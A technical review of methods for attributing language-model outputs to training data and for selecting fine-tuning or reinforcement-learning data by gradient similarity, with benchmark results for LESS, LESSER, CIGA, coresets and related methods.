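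Retraining the largest models hundreds of times is impractical. Liu and colleagues can compute several kinds of attribution score for a model with 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, but there is no comparable way to check the scores at that size. For large models, researchers have mostly judged attribution methods by reading the training examples they retrieve.

### Whether influential texts resemble the query

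In 2023, Roger Grosse and others used EK-FAC to estimate which training texts influenced the outputs of language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the influential texts mostly shared surface features with the query, such as overlapping words, while for the larger ones the connection was more abstract. This fits Kazdan and colleagues' finding that gradients reflect meaning more in more capable models. Neither result shows whether the influential texts taught the model what it needed for the query, and a text can look relevant to a reader without having had any effect.

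Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with controlled training data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself" (not "herself"). They kept the test sentences that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences must have taught those. Then they scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect version, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

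Among the gradient methods, K-FAC did best on all four patterns, finding up to 86% for one ("there are few cars", but not "there are all cars") and about 30% for reflexives such as "himself". The plain gradient comparison did worst, so curvature helped here too. Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant, for example "the boy hurt his knee" as support for "the boy hurt himself". BM25, the word-matching search, found reflexives perfectly because the correct and incorrect versions differ in exactly the word a search would look for. It equalled the best gradient method on one other pattern and did worse on the other two.

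Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one half. About a fifth of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This bias towards short texts comes from the outlier correction. Scaling every gradient to length 1 stops long gradients from dominating, but it also gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a whole paragraph.

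The retraining results show why a sentence that states a fact need not be influential. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts tested. After retraining without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and without many that mentioned only one, it still got about 400 of them right. Those answers could have come from other statements, related facts, or a general tendency to guess common answers.

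### Fact tracing and word search

In the fact-tracing benchmark task, a method must find the training documents that state a fact the model knows. In 2022, Akyürek and others found that BM25 beat the gradient method TracIn at this task. In 2025, Chang and others found that BM25 also beat TrackStar, the gradient method they had developed. On a third benchmark, BM25 did worse than gradient methods. The three benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks, so the disagreement is hard to interpret.

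Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned these facts only from the documents that state them. The queries used wording that appears in none of those documents.

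TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC dropped from about 70% to 45%. The other gradient methods never reached 35%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. On a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method found more than 32%. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the made-up function names and the deciding words of each rule appear in both the query and the right documents.

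Part of the decline with repetition is what the counterfactual definition predicts. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has little influence even though all of them state the fact. Yu and colleagues found another cause in how the scores treat individual tokens. The gradient of the usual loss on a token is

(1 − p) × the gradient of the token's negative log-odds,

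where p is the probability that the model gives the token and the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). By the end of fine-tuning, the model predicts the crucial tokens almost perfectly. A token with p = 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a badly predicted and irrelevant one with p = 0.2 keeps 80%. Averaging over the whole document then buries what is left.

They therefore used the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the plain dot product found 1% of the right documents. The top-ten average alone raised this to 30%, the log-odds gradient alone to 35%, and the two together to 100%. The gradients already contained the information needed to find these documents, but the standard scores weighted it badly. Over the whole benchmark, the combination added between 35 and 72 percentage points, depending on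 the method.

Changing the loss also helped in a causal test on an existing dataset of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, the log-odds gradient increased the fall for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using the log-odds gradient and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for the plain dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, at most six points either way, so how much it helps depends on how concentrated the evidence in a document is.

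These comparisons depend on what influence means, and researchers disagree about that. A fact-tracing score counts a document as influential if it contains the information, which anyone can check by reading it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) rejects this standard and holds that attribution "seeks causal influence rather than lexical similarity". It takes one training step on the retrieved texts, measures how much the probability of the model's output changes, and checks the result by retraining without those texts. By the causal standard, BM25's success at finding matching documents is weak evidence of influence, since the model might have given the same answer without them. But someone who wants to know whether a claim has a source in the training data needs the matching document, regardless of its effect on the parameters.

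### Twelve methods compared with one another

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth measured how far 12 methods from four families agree. They did not address which method is right.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw; scaled to length 1; scaled as Adam would; weighted by inverse curvature |
| The model's internal states | Final-layer state at the last token; final-layer average over tokens; summary of attention patterns |
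| Embedding similarity | Two separate text encoders |
| Shared words | BM25; TF-IDF; Jaccard similarity |

They used LoRA to fine-tune seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they computed the scores for 1,000 randomly chosen documents.

They measured agreement between methods in three ways. First, they compared the vectors behind the scores to check whether two methods place the same documents close together. Second, they computed the rank correlation between the scores that two methods give to all the documents for one query. Third, they trained a small classifier on random pairs of documents to predict which document one method would rank higher, using the difference between the other method's scores.

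By the first measure, gradient methods resembled one another, as did the two encoders, but only the encoders also had similar rankings. Agreement between families was low on every measure, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding scores was negligible. The documents whose embeddings are closest to a query's are generally not the ones whose gradients are most aligned with it. This pattern barely changed with the model and only slightly more with the dataset. One possible reason, based on reading the closest matches, is that BM25 often matched documents that shared a prompt template, such as an instruction to answer as a certain persona. In mathematics and coding, the methods that did agree tended to pick examples laid out in the same way.

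Even two gradient-based methods, the plain dot product and its curvature-weighted version, produced rankings with negligible correlation, yet the classifier could predict one from the other well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the ranking of all the data. They suggest this could explain why earlier studies found that methods needing less computation perform about as well as gradients on practical tasks.

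The explanation is untested, and the classifier's design makes it doubtful. The classifier has one coefficient and no constant, and it is fit separately for each query, so it can learn only whether to follow the other method's ranking or reverse it. Kendall's correlation measures how consistently two rankings put pairs in the same order. Suppose it is +0.5 for half the queries and −0.5 for the other half. The average correlation is zero, but the classifier is right 75% of the time because it has learned which queries to reverse. High accuracy with a correlation near zero therefore suggests that the rankings agree for some queries and oppose each other for others. Someone who replaced a method with one that needs less computation would not know which queries to reverse.

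Two methods can also give similar practical results for simpler reasons. Most tasks use only the top of a ranking. Suppose 10 documents out of 1,000 state a fact, and two methods both rank those 10 first but order the other 990 in unrelated ways. Both methods have perfect recall, yet their rank correlation is about 0.03. The overlap at the top was also low between families in this study, but a random sample of 1,000 documents may contain few that matter for a given query. Two methods can also choose different documents that teach the same thing, in which case training on either set would improve a model by about the same amount.

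Low agreement between two methods does matter when one filters the data for the other. Hinterleitner and colleagues used BM25, a word search, to pick the few candidates whose gradients they compared, which cut the number of comparisons by more than 99%. This did no harm in their experiment because the document they were looking for was always among the candidates. In ordinary use, a word search would discard many documents that the gradient method would have ranked highest, and Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a filter from the same family as the method used after it.

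## Choosing training data whose gradients match a target task

Attribution traces a prediction back to the data that a model has already trained on. The same scores can also be used to estimate which examples in a large pool would help a model most if it trained on them next. In targeted data selection, someone has a pool of perhaps 200,000 fine-tuning examples, a few sample questions from the target task, and a limit on how many examples to keep. The gradient approach keeps the examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the sample questions.

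### How LESS selects examples

LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, starts from the TracIn score, which sums gradient dot products over several checkpoints. Choosing data with this score is circular because the score depends on the model's parameters during training, which in turn depend on the data chosen. Adam adds to the problem because its steps also depend on earlier gradients. Xia and colleagues get around this with a five-step procedure that includes a short preliminary training run.

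1. Fine-tune the base model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. After each epoch, save the parameters and Adam's running averages.
2. At each of the four checkpoints, compute the LoRA gradient of every example in the pool, convert it into the step that Adam would take, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection.
3. Compute and compress the gradients of the sample questions without the Adam conversion, and average them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
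4. For each example and subtask, take the cosine at every checkpoint and add up the four cosines, weighted by the learning rate. The example's score is its highest total for any subtask.
5. Keep the 5% of examples with the highest scores and train the original base model on them.

The sample sets were small, with 285 questions for the 57 subjects of MMLU, 69 for the reasoning puzzles of BBH, and nine for TydiQA, one in each of nine languages. The table gives the original results for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. DSIR matches short word sequences, and RDS compares the model's last hidden state for each text.

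| Training data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 (shared words), 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR, 5% | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| RDS, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points across this model and two others. It also beat training on the whole pool in five of nine comparisons, a result Xia and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or harmful examples in the pool.

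With gradients from the untouched base model, the average score was 46.2, about the same as for random selection (46.0), compared with 49.3 for the standard method. The warm-up run therefore seems to matter, but the version without it also lacked the Adam conversion, so this test does not separate their effects.

Data chosen with Llama-2-7B's gradients also worked about as well for a larger model, and for a model from another family, as data chosen with those models' own gradients. This is surprising because the measure depends on the model. Xia and colleagues explain that such transfer requires the dot products between examples' gradients to be roughly equal in the two models. It could also happen if the scores mostly reflect coarse properties, such as the type of answer, that affect gradients similarly in every model.

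### Rewording the target questions

Xia and colleagues argue that LESS finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target, while other methods match surface cues. Their main illustration is a Bengali question from TydiQA that comes with a passage containing the answer. BM25 and RDS each ranked a Bengali text from an unrelated task first, one about filling in missing words and the other about detecting hate speech. LESS ranked first an English question that also came with such a passage.

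In this case, at least, the language of the text did not determine the ranking. The example is weaker evidence about the role of reasoning, because the English question also shares the Bengali question's answer format, and Kim and colleagues found that LESS's selections over-represent the target's format.

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, tested the claim by rewording the target questions without changing their content. They wrote five versions of the sample questions for each of five tasks. One version of the arithmetic set began "Solve the following math problem" and another "Work through the problem and give the answer". They ran the selection once per version and measured the overlap between the results with Jaccard similarity, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either.

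The table gives the average overlap for LESS and for CIGA, the proposed alternative. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a passage.

| Target task | LESS, Llama-2-7B | CIGA, Llama-2-7B | LESS, Qwen3-4B | CIGA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA | 41% | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| MMLU | 62% | 76% | 57% | 68% |
| BBH | 69% | 72% | 49% | 67% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46% | 52% | 13% | 22% |
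| HellaSwag | 23% | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Average | 48% | 58% | 40% | 49% |

Jaccard similarity understates how many examples two selections share. Two selections of equal size with a similarity of 48% share about 65% of their examples, and at 40% they share about 57%. Two random selections of 5% of the data would share only 5% of their examples. LESS therefore selects mostly the same examples when the wording changes, but on arithmetic with Qwen3-4B, two versions of the same questions led to selections that shared less than a quarter of their examples.

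CIGA uses the gradient of only one layer, chosen for each task. For every layer, Gu and colleagues measure the average length of the update produced by the sample questions and how much the update varies between versions of the same question. They put both on a common scale and pick the layer where length minus 0.7 times variation is highest. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between layers 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

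They then combine the ranking by gradient cosine at that layer with a ranking by embedding similarity. A candidate's final score is

(1 − β)/(60 + gradient rank) + β/(60 + embedding rank).

Suppose one candidate ranks 1st by gradient and 1,000th by embedding, while another ranks 30th on both. The first candidate scores higher with β = 0.2 (0.0133 against 0.0111), but the second scores higher with β = 0.5 (0.0111 against 0.0087). The method sets β separately for each task and lowers it when the gradients of different questions differ much more than the gradients of reworded copies of the same question.

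Most of the improvement in overlap came from the choice of layer, which alone reached 56% and 47%. Averaged over the five tasks, models trained on CIGA's selections scored 2.1 points above random selection on Llama-2-7B and 1.0 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for LESS. Most of CIGA's gain on Llama-2-7B came from TydiQA, the task on which Gu and colleagues tuned two of its settings. The gain was 6.6 points on TydiQA and averaged about 1 point on the other four tasks.

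Their results for LESS also differ from the original ones. On Llama-2-7B, LESS beat random selection by 5.1 points on TydiQA but trailed it by 0.3 on MMLU and 1.9 on BBH, where Xia and colleagues had reported gains of 3.7 and 2.6. The two groups used overlapping but different pools, so the benefit of LESS may depend on what the pool contains.

Low overlap makes individual choices hard to interpret, because LESS may select an example for one wording but not for another. The selections could still be good, since two different sets of examples could train equally good models.

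### Using only the last layer

LESSER, the method of Zhang and colleagues, shows that two equally useful selections can be very different. It replaces the LoRA gradients in LESS with the gradient of the last layer, which needs no backward pass because the error signals and hidden states that make it up are available after the forward pass. It also skips the warm-up and uses the base model directly.

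LESSER was tested on a pool of 197,196 instruction examples with four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, five target tasks, and budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, for 60 combinations in all. Three models were trained for each combination. The average gap between LESSER's score and LESS's was 1.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for RDS+, a method based on hidden states, and 2.6 points for random selection.

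These gaps are absolute values, so they show how closely the methods agree but not which is better. One unstable result also inflates the average gap to random selection. OLMo3-7B scored 28.7 on GSM8K after training on 5,000 random examples, but 61.5 with 1,000 and 70.0 with 10,000. Leaving out that combination lowers the average gap from 2.6 to 1.9 points.

LESSER and LESS reached similar scores with mostly different data. When each selected 5,000 examples, the average Jaccard similarity of the two selections was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the model, compared with about 0.01 for two random selections of that size. LESS also uses four warm-up checkpoints, so the choice of layers is not the only difference between the pipelines. But even with all gradients taken from the same base model, the ranking by last-layer gradient had a median correlation of only 0.52 with the ranking by full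 gradient. Adding gradients from the upper half of the network raised the correlation to 0.65.

### How different examples produce similar batches

Zhang and colleagues explain the similar scores by comparing batches, since a model trains on batches, not single examples. They subtract an estimate of the average random-batch gradient before comparing batches from different methods, because the gradients of even two random batches have a raw cosine similarity of 0.81.

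| Batches compared with a LESS batch | Median centred cosine |
|---|---|
| Another batch from the same LESS selection | 0.53 |
| LESSER | 0.29 |
| RDS+ | 0.03 |
| Random | about 0 |

Batches can have similar gradients even when single examples do not. Suppose that each selected example's centred gradient has length 1, with a component of 0.1 in a shared direction that favours the target task and the rest in a direction of its own. The gradients of two such examples have a cosine of 0.01. In an average over 128 examples, the shared component is still 0.1, while the individual parts partly cancel and shrink to about 0.09. The average gradients of two batches with no examples in common therefore have a cosine of 0.56. Any method that finds examples with this small shared component will produce batches with similar gradients, whichever examples it picks.

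Working backwards from 0.53 gives an average centred cosine of about 0.009 between two examples that LESS selected for the same task. The individual parts also explain why the rankings differ, because they add noise to each example's score, and that noise differs between the last layer and the whole network.

Ranking candidates by their last-layer gradients would not help if the chosen candidates' gradients in the other layers pointed away from the target task's gradient. Zhang and colleagues checked this using the 10% of candidates that ranked highest by last layer. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, these candidates also matched the target task better than average in the other layers. The median advantage in the other layers was 0.82 times the advantage in the last layer.

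All of these cosines come from the base model, before any training. This is less of a limitation because selection had most of its effect early. After 10 of 80 training steps, models trained on LESS or LESSER selections had achieved more than 80% of their largest fall in loss on the sample questions, compared with 35% for models trained on random data.

LESSER and LESS may perform alike because their batches are similar, but a selection can be good without resembling LESS's. RDS+ batches have almost no centred similarity to LESS batches, yet models trained on RDS+ batches often score as well as or better than those trained on LESS batches.

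### Gradients, hidden states and embeddings compared

The studies behind LESS and its successors use different pools, budgets and selection rules, so their main results are not comparable. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, held these fixed and changed one part at a time. They compared LESS's gradients with embedding similarity and RDS+, neither of which needs a backward pass. RDS+ averages the model's hidden states over a text, giving more weight to later tokens.

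One experiment sorted the pool into ten groups by closeness to the sample questions, trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each, and measured the loss on the sample questions. Closer groups consistently produced a lower loss only when closeness was measured with gradients. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with four models and found an average rank correlation between distance and loss of 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for LESSER and 0.06 for RDS+.

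Lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. On four of five tasks, the closest group by embedding similarity led to higher test scores than the closest group by gradient similarity, despite a much higher loss on the sample questions. Gradient similarity estimates the fall in loss, so it should predict loss well. Test scores also depend on whether the model can write a long answer correctly, and Xia and colleagues list this gap between loss and accuracy as a limitation of their method.

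The gradient method chose shorter texts than the other two methods on every task. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the other two remain competitive partly because they chose longer texts.

The table uses the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for a budget of 10,000 examples. Most of these scores come from Nayak and colleagues' experiments. Each entry is the gain over random selection, in points, averaged over four models.

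| Target task | LESS | LESSER | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TydiQA | +2.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | +3.1 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| BBH | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Python coding | −1.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

No method is best on every task. Gradients help most on TydiQA, where hidden states do worse than random selection, while hidden states help most on arithmetic. The arithmetic gains are somewhat overstated for all three methods because OLMo3-7B's scores with random data varied widely between runs.

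The number of selected examples affects the gain more than the choice between LESS and LESSER. Excluding OLMo3-7B on GSM8K, LESS beat random selection by an average of 2.3 points with 1,000 examples, 0.9 with 5,000 and 0.8 with 10,000. LESSER's average gains were 2.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The gain also depends on the model. With 1,000 examples, LESS gained 4.6 points on Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8 on Qwen3-4B, which already scored about 80 on GSM8K and 90 on coding with random data.

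Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the shrinking gains. It limits the advantage of the best possible selection over a random one, and the part of the limit that depends most on the budget B falls in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the data. With 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers this term by only 0.04%, so the theorem cannot explain the visible fall in practice unless the data occupy far fewer dimensions, as they suggest may be the case. A simpler reason is that the best matches are selected first, so each additional example resembles the target less, and a selection that included the whole pool would be the same as a random one.

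The result also depends on the selection rule and the candidate pool. The rule in LESS, which scores an example by its best match to any subtask, did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it picks examples close to only some of the sample questions. A round-robin rule, which goes through the sample questions in turn and picks the nearest remaining example for each, worked better at small budgets. When the researchers switched to the Dolci Instruct pool, hidden states and embeddings matched or beat gradients on test scores, although gradients still predicted the loss best.

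*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection at a much larger scale, choosing up to 2.5 million examples from pools of nearly 6 million. Many earlier methods did worse than random selection, and their results got worse as the pool grew. RDS+ was the main exception and beat the other methods across selection sizes. A larger pool may hurt because more examples that score highly for the wrong reason, such as an unusual format, fill the top of the ranking.

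Hidden-state methods also differ greatly from one another. RDS, which uses only the last token's state, did worse than random selection in Xia and colleagues' experiments, while RDS+ is often competitive with gradient-based selection. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from every layer. For each layer, it finds the main direction in which activations change between the first and last tokens of the sample questions, then ranks candidates by how far their activations extend along that direction.

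With 10% of a general instruction dataset, their method averaged 37.2 over nine tests, compared with 35.7 for a random 10% and 36.0 for the full dataset. Selecting data with sample questions from arithmetic alone gave the highest average, 37.7, higher than with sample questions from all five areas together. The data that most resembles a broad set of tasks may therefore not be the best data for them.

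### What selection costs

A method that selects data by gradient must process every candidate before it can discard any. LESS runs a forward and a backward pass on every example in the pool at each of four checkpoints.

| Method | Examples in the pool | Time on one A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, as timed by Zhang and colleagues | 197,196 | 56.2 hours |
| LESSER | 197,196 | 3.2 hours |
| LESS, as timed by Gu and colleagues | about 330,000 | 74.1 hours |
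| CIGA | about 330,000 | 21.4 hours |

Zhang and colleagues extrapolated their times from 10,000 examples and left out the warm-up, while Gu and colleagues included it. CIGA saves time mainly by using one checkpoint instead of four.

Computing gradients accounts for 97.0% to 99.7% of the arithmetic operations needed to select data with LESS and fine-tune on it once. The share is 97.0% at the largest budget, 10,000 examples, where choosing the examples takes about 32 times as much computation as training on them and about 1.6 times as much as training on the entire pool for two epochs. Using LESS for a single task therefore saves no computation and is worthwhile only if the selected data produces a better model than the full pool does.

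LESS can reuse the stored gradients for other target tasks, and each selection takes under a minute. With LESSER, selecting 10,000 examples and training on them takes about a fifth of the computation of training on the full dataset, so it can save computation even for a single target task.

A smaller model can also select the data. Nayak and colleagues used SmolLM, a 135-million-parameter model, to choose data for Llama-2-7B, and the results matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, did no better than random selection on several of them, and it is unclear how to tell in advance which small model will work.

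### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a checker assigns each answer a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. A problem's gradient is a sum over its answers, each weighted by its reward minus the problem's average reward. If the model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

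GradAlign (Ningyuan Yang and others, 2026) selects problems whose gradients have high cosine similarity with the average gradient of a set of target problems. It repeats the selection every few training steps because the model's answers change as it learns. Zhang and colleagues tested GradAlign with full gradients and with last-layer gradients.

In one test, the researchers replaced the rewards for half of 512 mathematics problems with coin flips, then compared methods for selecting 128 problems. Random selection would include 50% corrupted problems on average. Corrupted problems made up 27% of the selection using full gradients and 30% using last-layer gradients. Random rewards push the model in no consistent direction, so a corrupted problem's gradient is unlikely to align with the target's. A common rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time selected 87% corrupted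 problems, because coin flips make the model appear to solve every corrupted problem about half the time.

Another test aimed to improve performance on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. The pool had 34,000 problems, 12% of them from Countdown. Selecting with last-layer gradients reached the final accuracy of random selection in 70% fewer training steps, and it ended at the same accuracy as selecting with full gradients. Each result is an average of only two runs.

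In the first round of selection, the two kinds of gradient agreed on 69% of the problems, far more than LESSER and LESS agree in ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably partly because each problem's gradient already combines 16 answers, which cancels some of the noise in individual texts before the ranking.

### Scoring the steps of a worked solution

Fine-tuning data for reasoning often contains a long worked solution before the final answer, and some steps may be irrelevant. *GRACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each step separately. A step scores well if its gradient is similar to the gradient of the final answer (weighted 0.7) and to the average gradient of the preceding steps (weighted 0.3). An example's score is the average of its step scores. The method uses each example's own answer as the target, rather than sample questions from a target task.

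Computing a separate gradient for every step would take too long, so Li and colleagues use the derivative of the loss with respect to the last hidden state, which they can compute from a single forward pass. This keeps the error signal but leaves out the activations, so two steps could look aligned by this measure even if their true gradients are nearly orthogonal.

The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model for text and images, fine-tuned on a large set of worked mathematics solutions. The table gives average scores on ten test measures, as a percentage of the score after training on the whole dataset.

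| Data used | Random | LESS | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.4 | 90.4 | 100.2 |
| 10% | 98.5 | 95.5 | 103.2 |
| 20% | 101.4 | 101.7 | 108.8 |

Training on the whole dataset is a weak baseline here, because even training on a random 20% beat it. Li and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematics made the model lose some of its general abilities. More than half of the 8.8-point advantage at 20% comes from two related measures on MathVision, a visual mathematics test. LESS did worse than random selection at the smaller budgets, whereas for text models gradient selection helped most when the budget was small.

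## Choosing and ordering batches by their gradients

Most targeted selection methods score each example separately, so two copies of a good example get the same score and both enter the training set, even though the second may add very little. A batch made only of examples with aligned gradients moves the parameters quickly in the gradients' shared direction, but not in any other direction.

Suppose a dataset has four examples with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.75, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.95 with (1, 0) and 0.32 with (0, 1). Picking the two examples that best match the mean gives two copies of (1, 0), and a step on them does not move the second parameter. If we instead pick one copy of (1, 0) with weight 3 and (0, 1) with weight 1, their weighted average is exactly (0.75, 0.25), so a step on these two examples is the same as a step on all four.

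### Small subsets that reproduce the full gradient

A coreset is a small weighted subset of a dataset, used in place of the whole. In 2020, Baharan Mirzasoleiman, Jeff Bilmes and Jure Leskovec published CRAIG, an algorithm that builds coresets from gradients. Krishnateja Killamsetty and others followed with GRAD-MATCH in 2021.

CRAIG pairs every example with the selected example whose gradient is nearest, and looks for the selection that minimizes the total distance. Each selected example is weighted by the number of examples paired with it. In the dataset above, the three copies of (1, 0) are paired with one selected copy and (0, 1) is paired with itself, so the total distance is zero. This distance is an upper limit on the error in the summed gradient. Checking every subset would take too long, so CRAIG adds one example at a time, always the one that reduces the distance most.

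GRAD-MATCH directly reduces the error in the summed gradient, with an added penalty on large weights. It starts with the sum of all the examples' gradients, (3, 1), and picks the example whose gradient has the largest dot product with that sum, which is a copy of (1, 0). Ignoring the penalty, the best weight for this example is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from the sum leaves (0, 1). The other copies of (1, 0) have a dot product of 0 with this remainder, so GRAD-MATCH picks (0, 1) next.

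The two algorithms differ when gradients cancel. If three examples have gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (0, 1), and only one example can be kept, both algorithms pick the third. GRAD-MATCH gives it a weight of 1, which reproduces the sum exactly. CRAIG gives it a weight of 3, the number of examples it represents, so the step is three times too long.

Gradients change as a model learns, so both methods repeat the selection during training, usually with last-layer gradients to save time. Selecting by embedding would not give the same guarantee, because two identical photographs with different labels have the same embedding but can have nearly opposite gradients, and then no weight on one gradient reproduces the sum of both. Grouping by embedding should work about as well only where the examples in a group also have similar error signals.

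### Gradient diversity and batch size

Dong Yin and others (2018) defined gradient diversity as the sum of the gradients' squared lengths divided by the squared length of their sum. For n gradients of equal length, it is 1/n if they are identical and 1 if they are orthogonal. Yin and others proved that plain stochastic gradient descent can use batch sizes up to about n times the diversity without needing many more gradient computations than training on one example at a time. In the four-example dataset, the diversity is 4/10, so this limit is about 1.6 examples.

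On average, B small steps on single examples at learning rate η move the parameters as far along the mean gradient as one step on all B at once at learning rate Bη. But the expected squared length of the large step is 1 + (B − 1)α times the combined squared lengths of the small ones, where α is the coherence of the gradients. Longer steps do more harm where the loss curves. Since n times the diversity equals 1/α, this factor is close to 2 when the batch size reaches the limit.

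The coherence that Chatterjee and Zielinski connect with good generalisation therefore also limits the useful batch size. Their α of 0.0004 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet gives a limit of 2,500 images, while the α of 0.03 inferred for language-model instruction data gives about 30 examples. Larger batches may still train well, because the theorem only guarantees efficiency below the limit. The limit cannot be calculated from embeddings, because it depends on the lengths of the gradients and on whether they cancel.

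Varied gradients also help in active learning, which uses a model to choose the next examples for people to label. BADGE, which Jordan Ash and others introduced in 2020, computes each example's last-layer gradient as if the model's most probable answer were the correct label. With two classes and similar activations, this gradient is 40 times as long when the probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) as when they are (0.99, 0.01).

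BADGE then picks examples one by one, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an example's gradient and the nearest gradient already picked. It rarely picks examples the model is confident about, because their gradients are all near zero and therefore close together. It also avoids near-copies of earlier picks. In the original experiments, BADGE did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with, including one that picked varied examples using only the network's last hidden activations. Those activations can distinguish two images, but they don't measure how uncertain the model is about either.

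### Filtering out redundant gradients

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) filters reinforcement learning problems by sorting them by gradient length, then going down the list and keeping a problem only if the cosine between its gradient and that of every problem already kept is below a threshold. It uses gradients projected onto the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

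With this filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.5% when trained on all the data. The selected problems made up about 43% of the dataset. Using gradients at the hidden states, without the autoencoder, gave 50.8%. Some of the gain may come from a rule that kept every problem a small model always failed. Those problems have zero gradients, so the filter would otherwise drop them.

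This kind of filter does not weight the gradients it keeps. Of the four gradients above, it would keep one (1, 0) and the (0, 1), whose average is (0.5, 0.5), so training would follow the rare direction more than the data justify. This helps if the rare example is informative but hurts if it is mislabelled.

Other methods score a whole set at once. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) maximises the G-Vendi score, which estimates how many independent directions a set of gradients contains. To compute it, one divides the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise cosines by their sum, so that they act as proportions, and raises e to the power of their entropy. Two copies of (1, 0) score 1, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 2, and the four-example dataset scores 1.75. *Spokes* gives every document a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and keeps the documents with the largest weights.

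On a subset of 500,000 web documents, this raised the score by 489 over random sampling. Semantic deduplication, which removes pages with nearly identical embeddings, raised it by 7. Lee and colleagues then trained models with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Selecting for diversity alone beat random selection by 0.4 points on the web corpus DCLM and 0.5 points on the web corpus FineWeb. Adding a quality score raised these gains to 1.5 and 1.4 points. The combination beat quality filtering alone by 1.0 and 1.9 points, which implies that quality filtering alone was half a point better than random selection on DCLM and half a point worse on FineWeb.

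Models trained on semantically deduplicated data also performed worse than those trained with the combined method. This comparison does not settle whether gradients are better than embeddings, because deduplication removes close matches rather than maximising diversity. Gradient similarity and embedding similarity also favour different lengths of text. When Lee and colleagues scored only the first 768 tokens of each page, maximising diversity selected pages that averaged 1,482 tokens with gradients and 1,136 with embeddings, compared with 1,230 for random pages.

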